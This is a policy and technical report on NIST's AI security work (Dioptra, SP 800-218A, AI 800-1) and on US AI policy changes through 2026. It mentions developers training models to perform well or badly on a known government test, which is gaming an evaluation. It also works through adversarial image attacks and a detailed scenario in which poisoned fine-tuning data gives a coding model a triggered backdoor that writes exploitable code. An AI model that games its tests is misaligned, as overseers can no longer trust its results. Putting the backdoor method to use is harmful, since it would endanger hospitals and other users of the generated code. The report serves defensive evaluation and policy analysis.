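| Train | Dataset, training settings | None | Prepare the images, train the classifier, save both | Trained classifier and original test images |
| Attack | Method, largest permitted change | Classifier and original test images | Alter each image, save the new set | Altered test images |
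| Measure | Smoothing on or off | Classifier and one set of test images | Classify the images, count the correct answers | Accuracy |

The engineers attach the entrypoints to an experiment and run five jobs. The first trains the classifier and the second creates the altered images. The other three use the "Measure" entrypoint with different images and settings, so they know that the same code calculated every accuracy.

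| Test images | Smoothing | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Off | 1,920 | 96% |
| Altered | Off | 440 | 22% |
| Altered | On | 1,420 | 71% |

The classifier is 96% accurate when it isn't under attack. The attack reduces the number of correct answers by 1,480, and smoothing restores 980 of them, or about two-thirds. With 2,000 images, the margin of error on the 71% accuracy after smoothing is about 2 percentage points, so the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance.

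The engineers have not yet measured how smoothing affects accuracy on ordinary images. To do that, they need to run another job on the original images with smoothing on. If the accuracy is 90%, smoothing lowers accuracy from 96% to 90% when there is no attack, which is nearly always the case for a car.

The engineers also measured the 71% against an attacker who did not know about the defence. They made the altered images to fool the unprotected classifier and then smoothed them. A better-informed attacker would look for changes that still work after smoothing. To test this, the engineers would have to add smoothing to the attack task and generate new images. If accuracy then fell to 35%, most of the apparent protection would have come from the attacker's ignorance. Dioptra would store both results, but the engineers have to know that they need the second test.

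Average accuracy can also hide the most dangerous errors. At 71%, the classifier misreads 580 images. If the test set contains 100 stop signs, the classifier could be misreading all of them. NIST says Dioptra lets users learn how often and under what circumstances a system would fail, but to learn the circumstances here, the engineers would have to write a task that reports accuracy for each kind of sign.

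The engineers choose the largest permitted change for each run, so they can easily repeat the attack at 0.01, 0.02 and so on to see where accuracy begins to collapse. These results would apply only to small changes throughout an image. An attacker on a real road is more likely to put a sticker on the sign, which changes a small area a great deal and has to work from different distances and in different light. NIST describes such printed patches as another form of attack, and the carmaker would need separate tasks for them. Even if the model did well against both, an attack that nobody had tried could still succeed.

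### Which attacks and models it can test

The carmaker could also use Dioptra to test a poisoning attack by corrupting 1% of the training images and comparing the resulting classifier with one trained on the original images. To test a privacy attack, it could check whether an attacker can tell which photographs were in the training data.

The standard workers contain the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), an open library of attacks and defences, along with TensorFlow or PyTorch, two widely used programs for building neural networks. Users can also build workers with other software. NIST's examples include audio models and image classifiers. In practice, Dioptra can test almost any model that a Python program can run or send requests to.

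That flexibility means more work for the user. Much of Dioptra's value is in organizing tests, which someone still has to choose or write. The small businesses that NIST suggested as users may have nobody who can do this. They may also lack the hardware, since NIST officially tested the software on a server with four graphics processors.

Dioptra suits large language models less well. No chapter title in NIST's *Dioptra 1.1.0 documentation* mentions language models or agents. The hypothetical company with the coding model could still write a plugin that sends 500 requests for ransomware to the model's API and records the answers. It would also have to add its own way to judge them, because an answer has no correct label like "stop sign". It could run the code from each answer on an isolated computer or have an expert grade it.

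A model behind an API also weakens Dioptra's main advantage, because the snapshot would preserve the company's 500 requests and grading code but not a model on another organization's servers. If a hospital tested the coding model in March and repeated the job in June, the company might have updated the model in between. The hospital would then get a different result from the same settings and might not know why.

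Agents are even harder to test because the tasks in an entrypoint form a sequence without loops, whereas an agent keeps choosing new actions until it has finished. A user could put the agent's whole run inside one task, but would then have to write code to record each action and build a realistic environment of emails, files and websites. AgentDojo, which the U.S. AI Safety Institute used for its hijacking tests, already provides such environments.

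### Comparison with HEART

HEART is an open Python library that works with ART. Its *How to Simulate White Box Attacks* is a tutorial on using full knowledge of an image classifier to attack it, with drone images as the example data. The user works in a notebook, which combines code with its results. One attack, projected gradient descent, changes an image in many small steps, each chosen to increase the model's error. Another adds a visible patch to the image.

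| | Dioptra | HEART |
|---|---|---|
| What it is | A platform for running and recording experiments | A library of tools for attacking and testing models |
| Setting up | Install several containers, then write plugins and entrypoints | Install the library and open a notebook |
| Attacks | Any that the user adds, with ART in the standard workers | Methods that build on ART |
| Records | Saves the history and resources of each job | The user keeps the notebook and its results |
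| Suits | Many runs, several users, or results that others must check | A few tests of one model |

An engineer who wanted only the three accuracies in the road-sign example could probably get them faster with HEART. Dioptra is worth the effort when the carmaker wants to compare dozens of defences, or when a regulator asks a year later how the carmaker got the 71%. The carmaker could also use both by calling HEART's functions from a Dioptra plugin.

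### Users and maintenance

NIST expects developers to use Dioptra during development, buyers before a purchase, and auditors when they check a company's compliance. It also suggests using Dioptra to run competitions and to give red teams controlled access to a model.

There is little evidence that organizations outside NIST use Dioptra. The clearest known user is NIST's NCCoE, which showed an early version to a federal advisory board on information security, according to Potomac Officers Club's *NIST Showcases Platform for Testing Cybersecurity Solutions for Machine Learning Products*. In a draft of its project portfolio, NCCoE (2026) reports that several federal agencies have adopted solutions based on its network security work, but it names no organization that uses Dioptra. Some may use it without NIST's knowledge, since anyone can download the software.

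In January 2026, the NCCoE was adding features to make Dioptra easier to use and to help people design experiments. It was also connecting more open-source libraries to it and planned to demonstrate the software on genomic data later that year. None of this work specifically concerns language models or agents.

NCCoE's *All Projects* still listed Dioptra in November 2026, with the status "Preparing Draft", and described it as software for assessing "SI models". SI stands for super intelligence, the term US agencies adopted in 2026 for artificial intelligence in general. The listing shows that NIST had not abandoned the project, but it is weak evidence that anyone was still updating the code. Version 1.1.0 came out 19 months after version 1.0.0 and was still the latest release on PyPI in late May 2026. An organization that adopts Dioptra should therefore expect to write and maintain its own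 plugins for new attacks.

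## What the secure development profile adds for AI models

Dioptra measures how well a model performs under attack. SP 800-218A covers the security of the model's development, including whether someone could tamper with the model in the process. Booth and colleagues took most of the profile's tasks from the SSDF.

### The four groups of practices

NIST published the current SSDF, version 1.1, in February 2022. It contains 19 practices, which break down into 42 tasks. NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF*, the project's web page, sorts the practices into four groups:

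- Prepare the Organization (PO): a company sets security requirements, trains its staff and secures the computers on which it develops software.
- Protect the Software (PS): it controls who can change the code, lets customers check that a release is genuine, and archives each release.
- Produce Well-Secured Software (PW): it considers likely attacks during design, reviews and tests the code, and chooses safe default settings.
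- Respond to Vulnerabilities (RV): it looks for flaws after release, repairs them and works out what caused them.

Suppose a hospital's appointment system lets patients see one another's records by changing a number in a web address. A developer following the PW practices should find the flaw before release. If it doesn't, the RV practices should lead it to repair the flaw and check its other products for the same mistake.

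The SSDF describes outcomes and leaves the methods to the company. NIST does not intend it as a checklist. A company compares its current work with the practices, finds the gaps and decides which to close first, considering risk and cost.

### Why securing the code is not enough

In most software, the code determines what the program does, and a reviewer can read it. A model's behaviour also depends on its training data. A model trained on insecure programs may learn to write them, even if the training code has no errors.

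Booth and colleagues describe a "blurring of traditional boundaries between system code and system data" in AI systems. A finished model is hard to review because its weights are billions of numbers with no readable instructions. Some models are too complex for anyone to inspect thoroughly.

Record-keeping is harder too. A company can save every version of its training code, but the weights exist only after training, and the company may not be able to trace everything that happened to the data before training. Booth and colleagues recommend following the SSDF fully where possible and as far as is practical elsewhere, and documenting the parts of the model that its practices do not cover.

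### Priorities, recommendations, considerations and notes

The profile keeps the SSDF's 42 tasks, rewording a few, and adds six. It also suggests a priority for each task, which the SSDF does not. It rates 21 tasks high, meaning they are critically important to the security of AI model development compared with the others; 22 medium, meaning they directly support that security; and five low, meaning they are useful but generally no more important than most other tasks. Companies can change these ratings.

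Most tasks also have comments specific to AI. Recommendations (R) are things the organization should do, considerations (C) are things it should think about doing, and notes (N) give further information. For example, PS.1.1.R4 recommends allowing only indirect access to a model's weights, while PS.1.1.C1 suggests considering the stricter option of preventing all human access to them. Ten tasks have no comments because Booth and colleagues had nothing to add to the SSDF.

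The comments describe what to do but rarely how. Under PW.3.1, for instance, a developer should look for poisoned data, but the profile does not specify how many examples to inspect or which detection method works best. NIST was considering a later version that would add examples of how to carry out the tasks.

### The three audiences

The profile is for AI model producers, AI system producers and AI system acquirers. The hypothetical company that trains the coding model is a model producer. A business that builds the model into a tool for hospital technicians is a system producer, and a hospital that buys the tool is an acquirer.

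The task numbers give these organizations a common vocabulary. The hospital could require the business to carry out PW.8.2, which covers testing, and the business could ask the coding company for evidence that it has carried out PS.1.3, which covers the weights. Booth and colleagues suggest an agreement that assigns each task to one party and specifies how each party will attest that it has done its tasks.

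### The new tasks

The table lists the six tasks that are not in SSDF 1.1.

| Task | Priority | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| PO.5.3 | High | Continuously monitor software in development environments for suspicious activity |
| PS.1.2 | High | Protect training, testing, fine-tuning and aligning data from unauthorized access and changes |
| PS.1.3 | High | Protect model weights and configuration parameters in the same way |
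| PW.3.1 | High | Check data for poisoning, bias, lack of variety and tampering before using it |
| PW.3.2 | Medium | Track where data came from, and record which data has no known origin |
| PW.3.3 | Medium | Include adversarial samples in training and testing data |

PS.1.3 applies even when a company publishes its weights, although the recommendation to monitor their confidentiality covers only closed models. The company still has to prevent anyone from altering the files, because customers could otherwise download an attacker's version. Suggested protections include encryption, digital signatures, approval by more than one person and computers with no network connection. The company should also store weights separately from training data, so that an intruder who reaches one does not automatically reach the other.

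Under PO.5.3, monitoring tools should raise an alert when activity involving a model passes a risk threshold. If an engineer's account began copying the coding model's weights at three in the morning, an alert could let the security team stop the transfer before it finished. The company has to choose the threshold, and if it is too low, the team may start to ignore the alerts.

Booth and colleagues added recommendations to the existing tasks for testing and for responding to vulnerabilities, but created no new tasks in these areas. PW.8.1 now mentions red-teaming and adversarial testing, and under PW.8.2 a company should retest a model whenever it retrains the model or adds a data source. PW.7.2 includes scanning every model for malware and backdoors, which is demanding because NIST's report on adversarial machine learning describes no method that finds every backdoor.

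The additions on vulnerability response reflect how hard it is to repair a model. A programmer can often fix ordinary software by changing a few lines, but a company may have to retrain a model, which can be slow and expensive. Under RV.2.2, the company should decide in advance when it would stop using a model and when to return to an earlier version. It should also consider how it would keep working without the model. For example, a hospital that relied on the technicians' tool could keep a manual procedure for urgent repairs.

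### A poisoned fine-tuning dataset

Suppose the coding company buys 50,000 programming problems with answers from an outside supplier and uses them to fine-tune its model. A dishonest employee of the supplier has altered 50 of them, or 0.1%. All 50 problems mention a certain library for handling patient records, and their answers contain a subtle security flaw. In this form of backdoor poisoning, the fine-tuned model works normally until a hospital's programmer mentions that library, and then it writes code that an attacker can exploit.

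| Stage | Main tasks | What the company does | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | PO.1.3 | Gives the supplier its security requirements | Poisoning that the supplier does not know about |
| Delivery | PW.4.4, PW.3.2 | Checks that the files are intact and records their origin | Data that the employee poisoned before delivery |
| Before training | PW.3.1 | Looks for anomalies and has people read some examples | A small number of plausible examples |
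| Training | PS.1.2, PO.5.3 | Guards the stored data and monitors its systems | Data that was already poisoned when it arrived |
| Before release | PW.7.2, PW.8.2 | Scans the model for backdoors and tests it | A trigger that the tests do not contain |
| After release | RV.1.1, RV.2.2, RV.3.1 | Investigates reports, withdraws the model and looks for the cause | Insecure code that customers have already installed |

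PO.1.3 covers commercial software components, and PW.4.4 includes datasets among the AI components a company might acquire. The company can therefore ask the supplier to attest to the data's origin and integrity. But if one of the supplier's employees has secretly poisoned the data, the supplier may still sign in good faith. A cryptographic hash would not reveal the poisoning either if the supplier calculated it after the employee altered the files.

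PW.3.1 offers the best chance of catching the attack early. If reviewers read 200 examples at random, the probability that they see at least one of the 50 poisoned ones is about

1 − (1 − 200/50,000)⁵⁰ ≈ 18%

They would have to read about 2,900 examples to raise it to 95%, and would still have to notice the flaw. The company can check these answers more thoroughly than most data because they are programs, so it can run an ordinary security scanner on all 50,000. The scanner would probably catch a careless attacker's flaw, but a careful attacker could run the same scanners first and choose a flaw they miss.

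Protecting the data in storage does not help, because the poisoned examples are already in the files. Monitoring would probably not detect the poisoning either, because the training run uses approved data on approved computers and finishes normally.

Under PW.8.2, the company should test the model again because it has added a source of data. But if only one in 20,000 ordinary programming requests mentions the library, a test of 2,000 such requests has about a 10% chance of including one that does. The company could raise that chance by writing tests that resemble the supplier's examples. It could then run them on the model both before and after fine-tuning, and look for subjects on which the new version writes less secure code.

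If all of this fails, the company may first hear of the problem from a hospital. It can go back to the version from before fine-tuning, which is much cheaper than training a new model from scratch, but it needs the dataset to find the cause. Booth and colleagues note that reviewing the data afterwards helps such investigations, but they list keeping the data only as a consideration (PS.1.2.C1) and give the wider task of archiving each release (PS.3.1) a low priority. A company that followed only the recommendations in the high-priority tasks might have deleted the dataset after training.

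The company can also use the records from PW.3.2 to find other models it trained on the supplier's data and examine them under RV.3.3. It has to warn its customers too, because withdrawing the model does not repair the code the model has already written.

The hospital and the business that built the tool could do little to prevent the attack. Under PS.2.1, the coding company should provide digital signatures, but these confirm only that customers have the model the company released, even if that model contains a backdoor. Disclosing the origin of the training data is only a consideration (PS.3.2.C1), so customers may not know about the outside supplier unless they ask for this information in the contract.

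### What the profile leaves out

The profile covers obtaining data, designing, training, fine-tuning and evaluating a model, and building it into other software. It leaves out the deployment and operation of AI systems, so a hospital would need other guidance to decide, for instance, which of its staff may use the technicians' tool. The boundary is not entirely clear, though, because under RV.1.1 a developer should log and analyse all of a model's inputs and outputs, which would presumably include those of customers.

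The profile also leaves out most data governance. It covers protecting training data, for example, but not whether a company has the right to use that data. Booth and colleagues state that the SSDF and the profile address only cybersecurity risk, and they refer readers to other NIST documents for privacy, bias and other risks. PW.3.1 includes checking data for bias, but as part of preventing data from harming the model's security.

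The profile has no separate rules for code written by an AI system. Booth and colleagues assume that a company should check all source code for vulnerabilities, whether a person or an AI system wrote it. CIS and SAFECode (2026), two organizations that promote software security, take the same position in a guide based on the SSDF. They updated the guide in July 2026 with more material on AI.

### The April draft and the July final

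NIST gathered suggestions at a workshop in January 2024 and released the draft that April. Booth and colleagues thank the public for numerous comments but do not list them. One came from OpenPolicy (2024), a company that helps technology firms take part in policymaking and works with several that specialize in AI security.

OpenPolicy argued that traditional security methods were too slow and manual for attacks on AI, and proposed adding automated tools or continuous checks to many of the tasks. It asked NIST to recommend continuous instead of periodic audits of models, add "automated agents" to the list of threats, and say more about risks that arise after development. NIST adopted none of these three requests. The draft already recommended relying mainly on automation to scan and test models, so the disagreement was partly about how often to repeat that advice. OpenPolicy's partners also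 stood to gain from guidance that told developers to buy such tools. But NIST's later tests supported its concern about agents by showing how easily attackers could hijack them.

Because OpenPolicy quoted the draft task by task, its letter also shows how NIST changed the wording.

| Subject | April 2024 | July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of data (PW.3.2) | Track the origin of all data | Track it when known, and document which data has no known origin |
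| Adversarial samples (PW.3.3) | Use them to improve the detection of attacks | Use them to improve the prevention of attacks, with controls on the samples |
| Design review (PW.2.1) | By an independent person, automated processes or both | By both |
| Acquired models (PW.4.4) | Test for vulnerabilities | Test for vulnerabilities and malicious content |
| Response to a flaw (RV.2.2) | Be prepared to return to an earlier model | Set criteria for stopping use and for returning to an earlier model |

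The change to PW.3.2 makes the task more realistic, since a developer that collects text from millions of websites cannot establish who wrote all of it. It also allows a developer to train on data of unknown origin as long as it keeps a record. A developer that bought the data has less excuse for not knowing its origin, because it can refuse to pay a supplier that will not explain where the data came from. Most of the other changes in the table made the profile stricter. For example, the coding company can no longer satisfy PW.2.1 with an automated check alone.

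### Its standing in December 2026

The profile still appears to be in force as guidance. NIST listed it as final in March 2026, the SSDF project page still did so after an update on 13 April, and there is no sign that NIST has since withdrawn or replaced it. Booth and colleagues wrote it in response to the Biden administration's order, but its legal basis did not end with that order, because NIST issued it under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014. That act makes NIST responsible for security guidelines for federal information systems.

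The SSDF, the framework on which the profile builds, is being revised. In June 2025, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14306* on cybersecurity, which called for an update to the SSDF. NIST released a draft that December, *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025). It adds a practice on continuous improvement (PO.6) and one on reliable software updates (PS.4), which together contain seven tasks. NIST planned to publish the final version by 31 March 2026, but its project page still listed version 1.1 as final in mid-April, and no final version 1.2 is known to have appeared since.

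The draft of version 1.2 does not mention AI or the profile. Its version of PS.1 covers code but not training data or weights, so NIST has not moved the AI additions into the main framework. SP 800-218A is still written for version 1.1, and a developer using it with version 1.2 would have to work out how the new tasks apply to models. Under PS.4, for example, customers should preferably control when they receive updates. A company that offers a model through an API could meet this by keeping the old model available while customers test the new one, but the draft has no advice on this.

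The profile and the draft also use the number PW.3 differently. In the profile, it is the practice of checking data before training. The draft lists it as a retired number that once referred to checking third-party software, which PW.4 now covers. A contract that requires a supplier to follow "PW.3" should therefore name SP 800-218A as well.

None of these documents requires federal suppliers to attest that they follow the profile. Booth and colleagues mention attestation only as something buyers and producers can agree on, although an agency could make it a condition of a contract. The draft revision of the SSDF drops an appendix that linked the framework to *Executive Order 14028*, an earlier order on the nation's cybersecurity. This removal does not settle what suppliers must attest to, because any such duty would come from procurement rules or a contract, not the SSDF. A company that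 sells AI systems to the government should check both before assuming the profile is optional.

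## What the 2025 change of policy did to the documents

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, five days after NIST released the second draft of AI 800-1, its guidance on foundation-model misuse. This cancelled the instructions that led to most of NIST's AI documents, but not the documents themselves. NIST has since left its finished guidance in place and appears to have neither completed nor withdrawn the AI 800-1 draft.

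### What the revocation did in law

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch, and a later president can cancel it without asking Congress. After the order was revoked on 20 January 2025, the Secretary of Commerce no longer had to produce guidelines under section 4.1(a). Guidance that NIST had already published remained available, because work done under an order stands until the agency withdraws or replaces it. Developers had no duty to follow the guidance either before or after the revocation.

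Other parts of the order had been binding. President Trump revoked the order within hours of taking office. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) describes the revocation as dismantling a system that had required companies to share safety data on advanced AI with the government.

On 23 January, President Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made it US policy to strengthen the country's lead in AI. He told senior advisers to review, with agencies, everything the government had done under the revoked order. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy, as far as the law allowed. The new order required the White House budget office to revise two memorandums on the government's own use and purchase of AI, but did not mention any NIST publication. AI 800-1 fell within the review because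 NIST had written it in response to the revoked order. No public finding about the draft is known, so it is unclear whether the reviewers objected to it, accepted it or never reached a decision.

NIST also had authority that did not depend on the order. In AI 800-1, the U.S. AI Safety Institute cites the National AI Initiative Act, under which NIST develops guidelines and standards for AI. The draft places the Act in title 14 of the US Code, apparently a mistake for title 15. The Federal Register's *Request for Comments on AISI's Draft Document* (2025) cites another section of title 15, which covers NIST's general functions. A president cannot repeal either law, so NIST could finish AI 800-1 without the order, but neither law requires it to publish this particular guidance.

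The draft's other basis, the national security memorandum of 24 October 2024, did call for such guidance. Revoking the order did not revoke the memorandum, but a president can cancel a memorandum as easily as an order, and its current status is unclear.

The draft still takes its definition of a dual-use foundation model from the revoked order, but it quotes the definition in full, so developers can go on using it. The draft also refers readers to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, another Biden administration document. NIST could easily change these citations in a final version, but deciding whether the guidance still suited the new administration's aims would be harder.

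### Where AI 800-1 stands

After the order ended, NIST updated its announcement of the second draft on 4 February 2025 and continued to invite comments until 15 March.

No later version has been found. In March 2026, a year after the deadline, NIST's online announcement still described the comment period as open. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), a web page listing the institute's guidance, also still listed AI 800-1 as a second public draft. The page used the name U.S. AI Safety Institute nine months after the unit had been renamed, so NIST had probably stopped maintaining the page. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, an outside record of the draft's progress, has no entry after comments closed.

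In slides for an advisory committee on 27 March 2026, NIST (2026) listed three newer publications in the same series, AI 800-2, AI 800-3 and AI 800-4, but not AI 800-1, the misuse guidance. This is weak evidence that NIST had abandoned the guidance, because the slide was about evaluating AI systems and didn't need to include every unfinished draft. There is also no known notice of withdrawal. AI 800-1 is therefore best described as a draft on which NIST has shown no public activity since early 2025.

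The hypothetical company with the coding model can still follow NIST AI 800-1, but should specify which version it means. If a hospital's contract requires the company to comply with "NIST AI 800-1" without specifying a draft, the two could disagree about whether the company needs a risk threshold for each threat profile, a recommendation that appears only in the July 2024 draft. Specifying the second public draft in the contract avoids that dispute.

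By contrast, NIST published the current edition of its report on adversarial machine learning on 24 March 2025, nine days after comments on AI 800-1 closed and two months after the revocation. The report did not depend on the order, and it updated an edition that NIST had already completed. It also describes attacks and defences without advising companies on whether to release a model, a more contentious subject.

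One of its authors worked at the U.S. AI Safety Institute. The new administration allowed NIST to publish work on AI security, including work by the institute's staff, so the revocation alone probably does not explain the delay to AI 800-1. The loss of the instruction, changes of leadership and new priorities may all have contributed, but no public evidence shows which mattered most.

### From AISI to CAISI

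Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in February 2025. According to Capacity's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'*, Wired magazine reported that staff received instructions to prioritize reducing ideological bias in the systems they evaluated, and that managers encouraged them to test tools that could strengthen America's position in AI.

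On 3 June 2025, Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It would stay inside NIST. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he argued that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that these standards would no longer limit innovators. He gave CAISI several tasks:

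- develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems;
- make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for risks to national security;
- compare US AI systems with those of adversaries, and look for backdoors and foreign influence in the latter;
- represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of its technology.

CAISI was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The two long appendices to AI 800-1 cover these risks, so much of the draft would fit the new unit's work. The draft also covers sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults, and public reports on how companies manage risk. These parts fit less well because they are not on Lutnick's list. The list also contains no instruction to finish the guidance.

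Lutnick's complaint about regulation is hard to apply to AI 800-1, because developers could ignore the document. The complaint is stronger if state lawmakers or courts turn voluntary guidance into a legal standard, as SIIA feared. The Biden administration's reporting requirement was a clearer example of a burden on companies.

Outside observers disagreed about how much had changed. Writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie said in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that the institute's core mission would continue under a new name, and credited support from both parties. In an opinion piece that Harvard Kennedy School republished in part, Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and international competition.

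In *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, Oduro (2025), a policy manager at the research organization Data & Society, objected to CAISI's role as industry's main point of contact. The earlier institute had aimed to work with universities and civil society as well as companies. By her account, the 2025 change widened a gap that already existed under President Biden. At the November 2023 workshop that began the institute's work, she had asked NIST to consider bias and discrimination in every working group. NIST did not take up the request, and a proposed group on society and technology later became one on safety and security.

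### The AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, with more than 90 recommended actions for federal agencies. According to NIST, over 25 of them name NIST. These include developing better ways to evaluate AI, testing models for risks to national security, writing guidelines that help federal agencies run their own tests, and setting security standards for AI data centres. NIST was also to examine whether Chinese models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's positions or censored answers. None of the instructions that NIST quotes in its March 2026 slides concerns finishing AI 800-1.

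The plan calls for NIST to revise the AI RMF, the framework behind the other documents, to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. These changes would not affect the framework's four functions or its definition of risk. But the Generative AI Profile ties each suggested action to a part of the AI RMF, and one of the profile's 12 risks includes disinformation, so NIST might have to revise the profile as well. In March 2026, NIST listed a revised AI RMF among its future work, and no revised version is known to have appeared since.

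The plan also supported new technical guidance, but the administration chose different subjects from those in the 2023 order. NIST's later publications on benchmarks and on incidents involving AI agents both followed recommendations in the plan.

### Testing agreements with developers

CAISI continued to test models before their release. On 5 May 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some on advanced models that were still unreleased. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none, and evaluators from other agencies could take part. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings.

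Reports differ on which older agreements changed. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* says OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their 2024 deals. The announcement mentions renegotiated partnerships but does not name those two companies, and Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* takes the phrase to mean earlier partnerships with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

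Some of this testing resembles the red-teaming that AI 800-1 recommends. According to NIST's slides, CAISI's agreements with developers can include a waiver of the terms of service so that the center can try to jailbreak a model. However, CAISI does the testing instead of the developer, and it can keep the results confidential. If the coding company took part, it might learn of a weakness in time to fix it, but a hospital considering buying the model might never see the findings.

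### The unpublished White House framework

On 2 June 2026, President Trump extended the voluntary approach with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He gave three departments, working partly through the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, 60 days to design a framework for testing powerful models with their developers.

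The order introduced the term "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their cybersecurity ability. The table compares this approach with the revoked order's.

| Subject | Order of October 2023 | Order of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Dual-use foundation models | Covered frontier models |
| How a model qualifies | Broad training, tens of billions of parameters and high performance on dangerous tasks | Cyber ability above a threshold in a classified test |
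| Dangers in the definition | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control and other serious risks | Cyberattacks |
| NIST's role | Write guidelines for developers | Advise other agencies, through the Secretary of Commerce |

The 2026 definition is based directly on a model's ability, which avoids using parameter counts as a guide to danger. But it does not cover biology or chemistry, and its test is classified, so a developer cannot apply it. The coding company would have to ask the government whether its model qualified.

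If the model did qualify, the company could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. If it planned to let selected security teams use the model from 1 October, government testers could begin on 1 September, and officials could help choose the teams. AI 800-1 also recommends early access for defenders. But the order creates no power to stop a release, and under section 3(c) nothing in that part of the order authorizes a compulsory licence for new models. The company would still have to decide for itself whether the remaining risk to hospitals was acceptable.

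The administration completed the framework by the start of August and arranged a meeting with companies to discuss it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before that meeting, and that companies without an invitation might have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms. On 10 September, CBS News reported that the White House had still not published the framework.

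This secrecy is partly justified because a published test could show attackers which abilities the government considers most dangerous, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on it. These reasons apply less to the framework's general terms, such as who can take part and how the government protects a company's secrets. Outsiders found gaps in both drafts of AI 800-1 after NIST published them for comment, but they could not do the same for a framework they had not seen.

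### "Super intelligence" and the change to CAISSI

On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered executive agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI". The official record is the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order covers websites, reports, letters and other official communications as far as the law permits, but not terms in statutes.

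The full text of Donald Trump's order, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, defines "super intelligence" as covering exactly the technologies in the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence. The term therefore includes a machine-learning spam filter, whereas in AI safety research "superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than people. The president's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition, but only Congress could put one into a statute.

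The administration argued that the name "artificial intelligence" undersold the technology. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* quotes a White House fact sheet saying that the term implies merely imitating or automating human thought. President Trump had also told the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Hindustan Times instead describes the change as an attempt to improve the technology's public image, and cites a poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter controls on AI.

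Agencies do not have to alter earlier documents, so AI 800-1 and the other publications can keep their titles. A reader who searches NIST's website for guidance may now need to try both terms. Someone who finds "SI models" in a description of Dioptra, for example, could also wrongly assume that NIST has software for testing machines more intelligent than people.

CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the autumn of 2026. The exact date is unclear, but ExecutiveGov used the new name in an October article on practices for handling incidents caused by AI agents. The same article refers to an SI Consortium at NIST and a Super Intelligence Security Center at the NSA. The full name of the unit that wrote AI 800-1 no longer includes "safety" or "AI".

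### Leadership, money and independence

By November 2026, CAISI had no permanent director. Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, had taken over that spring and lost the job after four days. Tom's Hardware cites a Washington Post report that White House officials were worried about his links to Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST became acting director.

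AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, a news report from November, puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart receives. The money has to cover evaluations as well as guidance, which may be another reason AI 800-1 remains unfinished, although AP does not mention the draft.

AP also reports, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously, that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that the White House might change or suppress findings that were inconvenient for technology companies. Others thought a closer connection to the president could bring the center more attention and money. Both could happen, since an office that increases the center's budget would also gain influence over its work.

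According to AP, members of Congress began asking in August why the center had already stopped publishing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. The center still helped write the incident practices that appeared in October. Without the test reports, a company that followed AI 800-1 would know less about the proxy models it might compare with its own.

The administration argues that voluntary cooperation produces useful tests without slowing US companies. CAISI's 40 or more evaluations give this some support, as does competing developers' willingness to supply unreleased models. In September 2026, President Trump also asked leading companies to sign a voluntary safety pact and engage in what he called "tremendous self-policing". The White House told AP that he had established a Super Intelligence Force and asked his science and technology advisers for a report on risks.

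Critics replied that the public had no good way to check the results. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told AP that letting companies police their own models without defining the government's role weakened independent checks. He also thought treating model safety as a national security matter gave too little attention to privacy, civil rights and consumer protection. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked what government testers were supposed to do if companies also hired their own evaluators.

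Government testers may have an advantage over private evaluators because they can use classified information about threats, and private evaluators may depend on developers for access and payment. But outsiders benefit little from this if the government does not publish even a summary of its findings.

### Status of the documents in December 2026

The policy change has left most of the documents unchanged. In the table, "no change known" means that no revision or withdrawal has been found, not that NIST has confirmed the document's status.

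| Document | Latest version | Status | Relation to the revoked order |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-1, AI RMF | Version 1.0, January 2023 | Final; NIST plans a revision | Older than the order |
| NIST AI 100-2, adversarial machine learning taxonomy | E2025, March 2025 | Final; no later edition known | Separate from the order |
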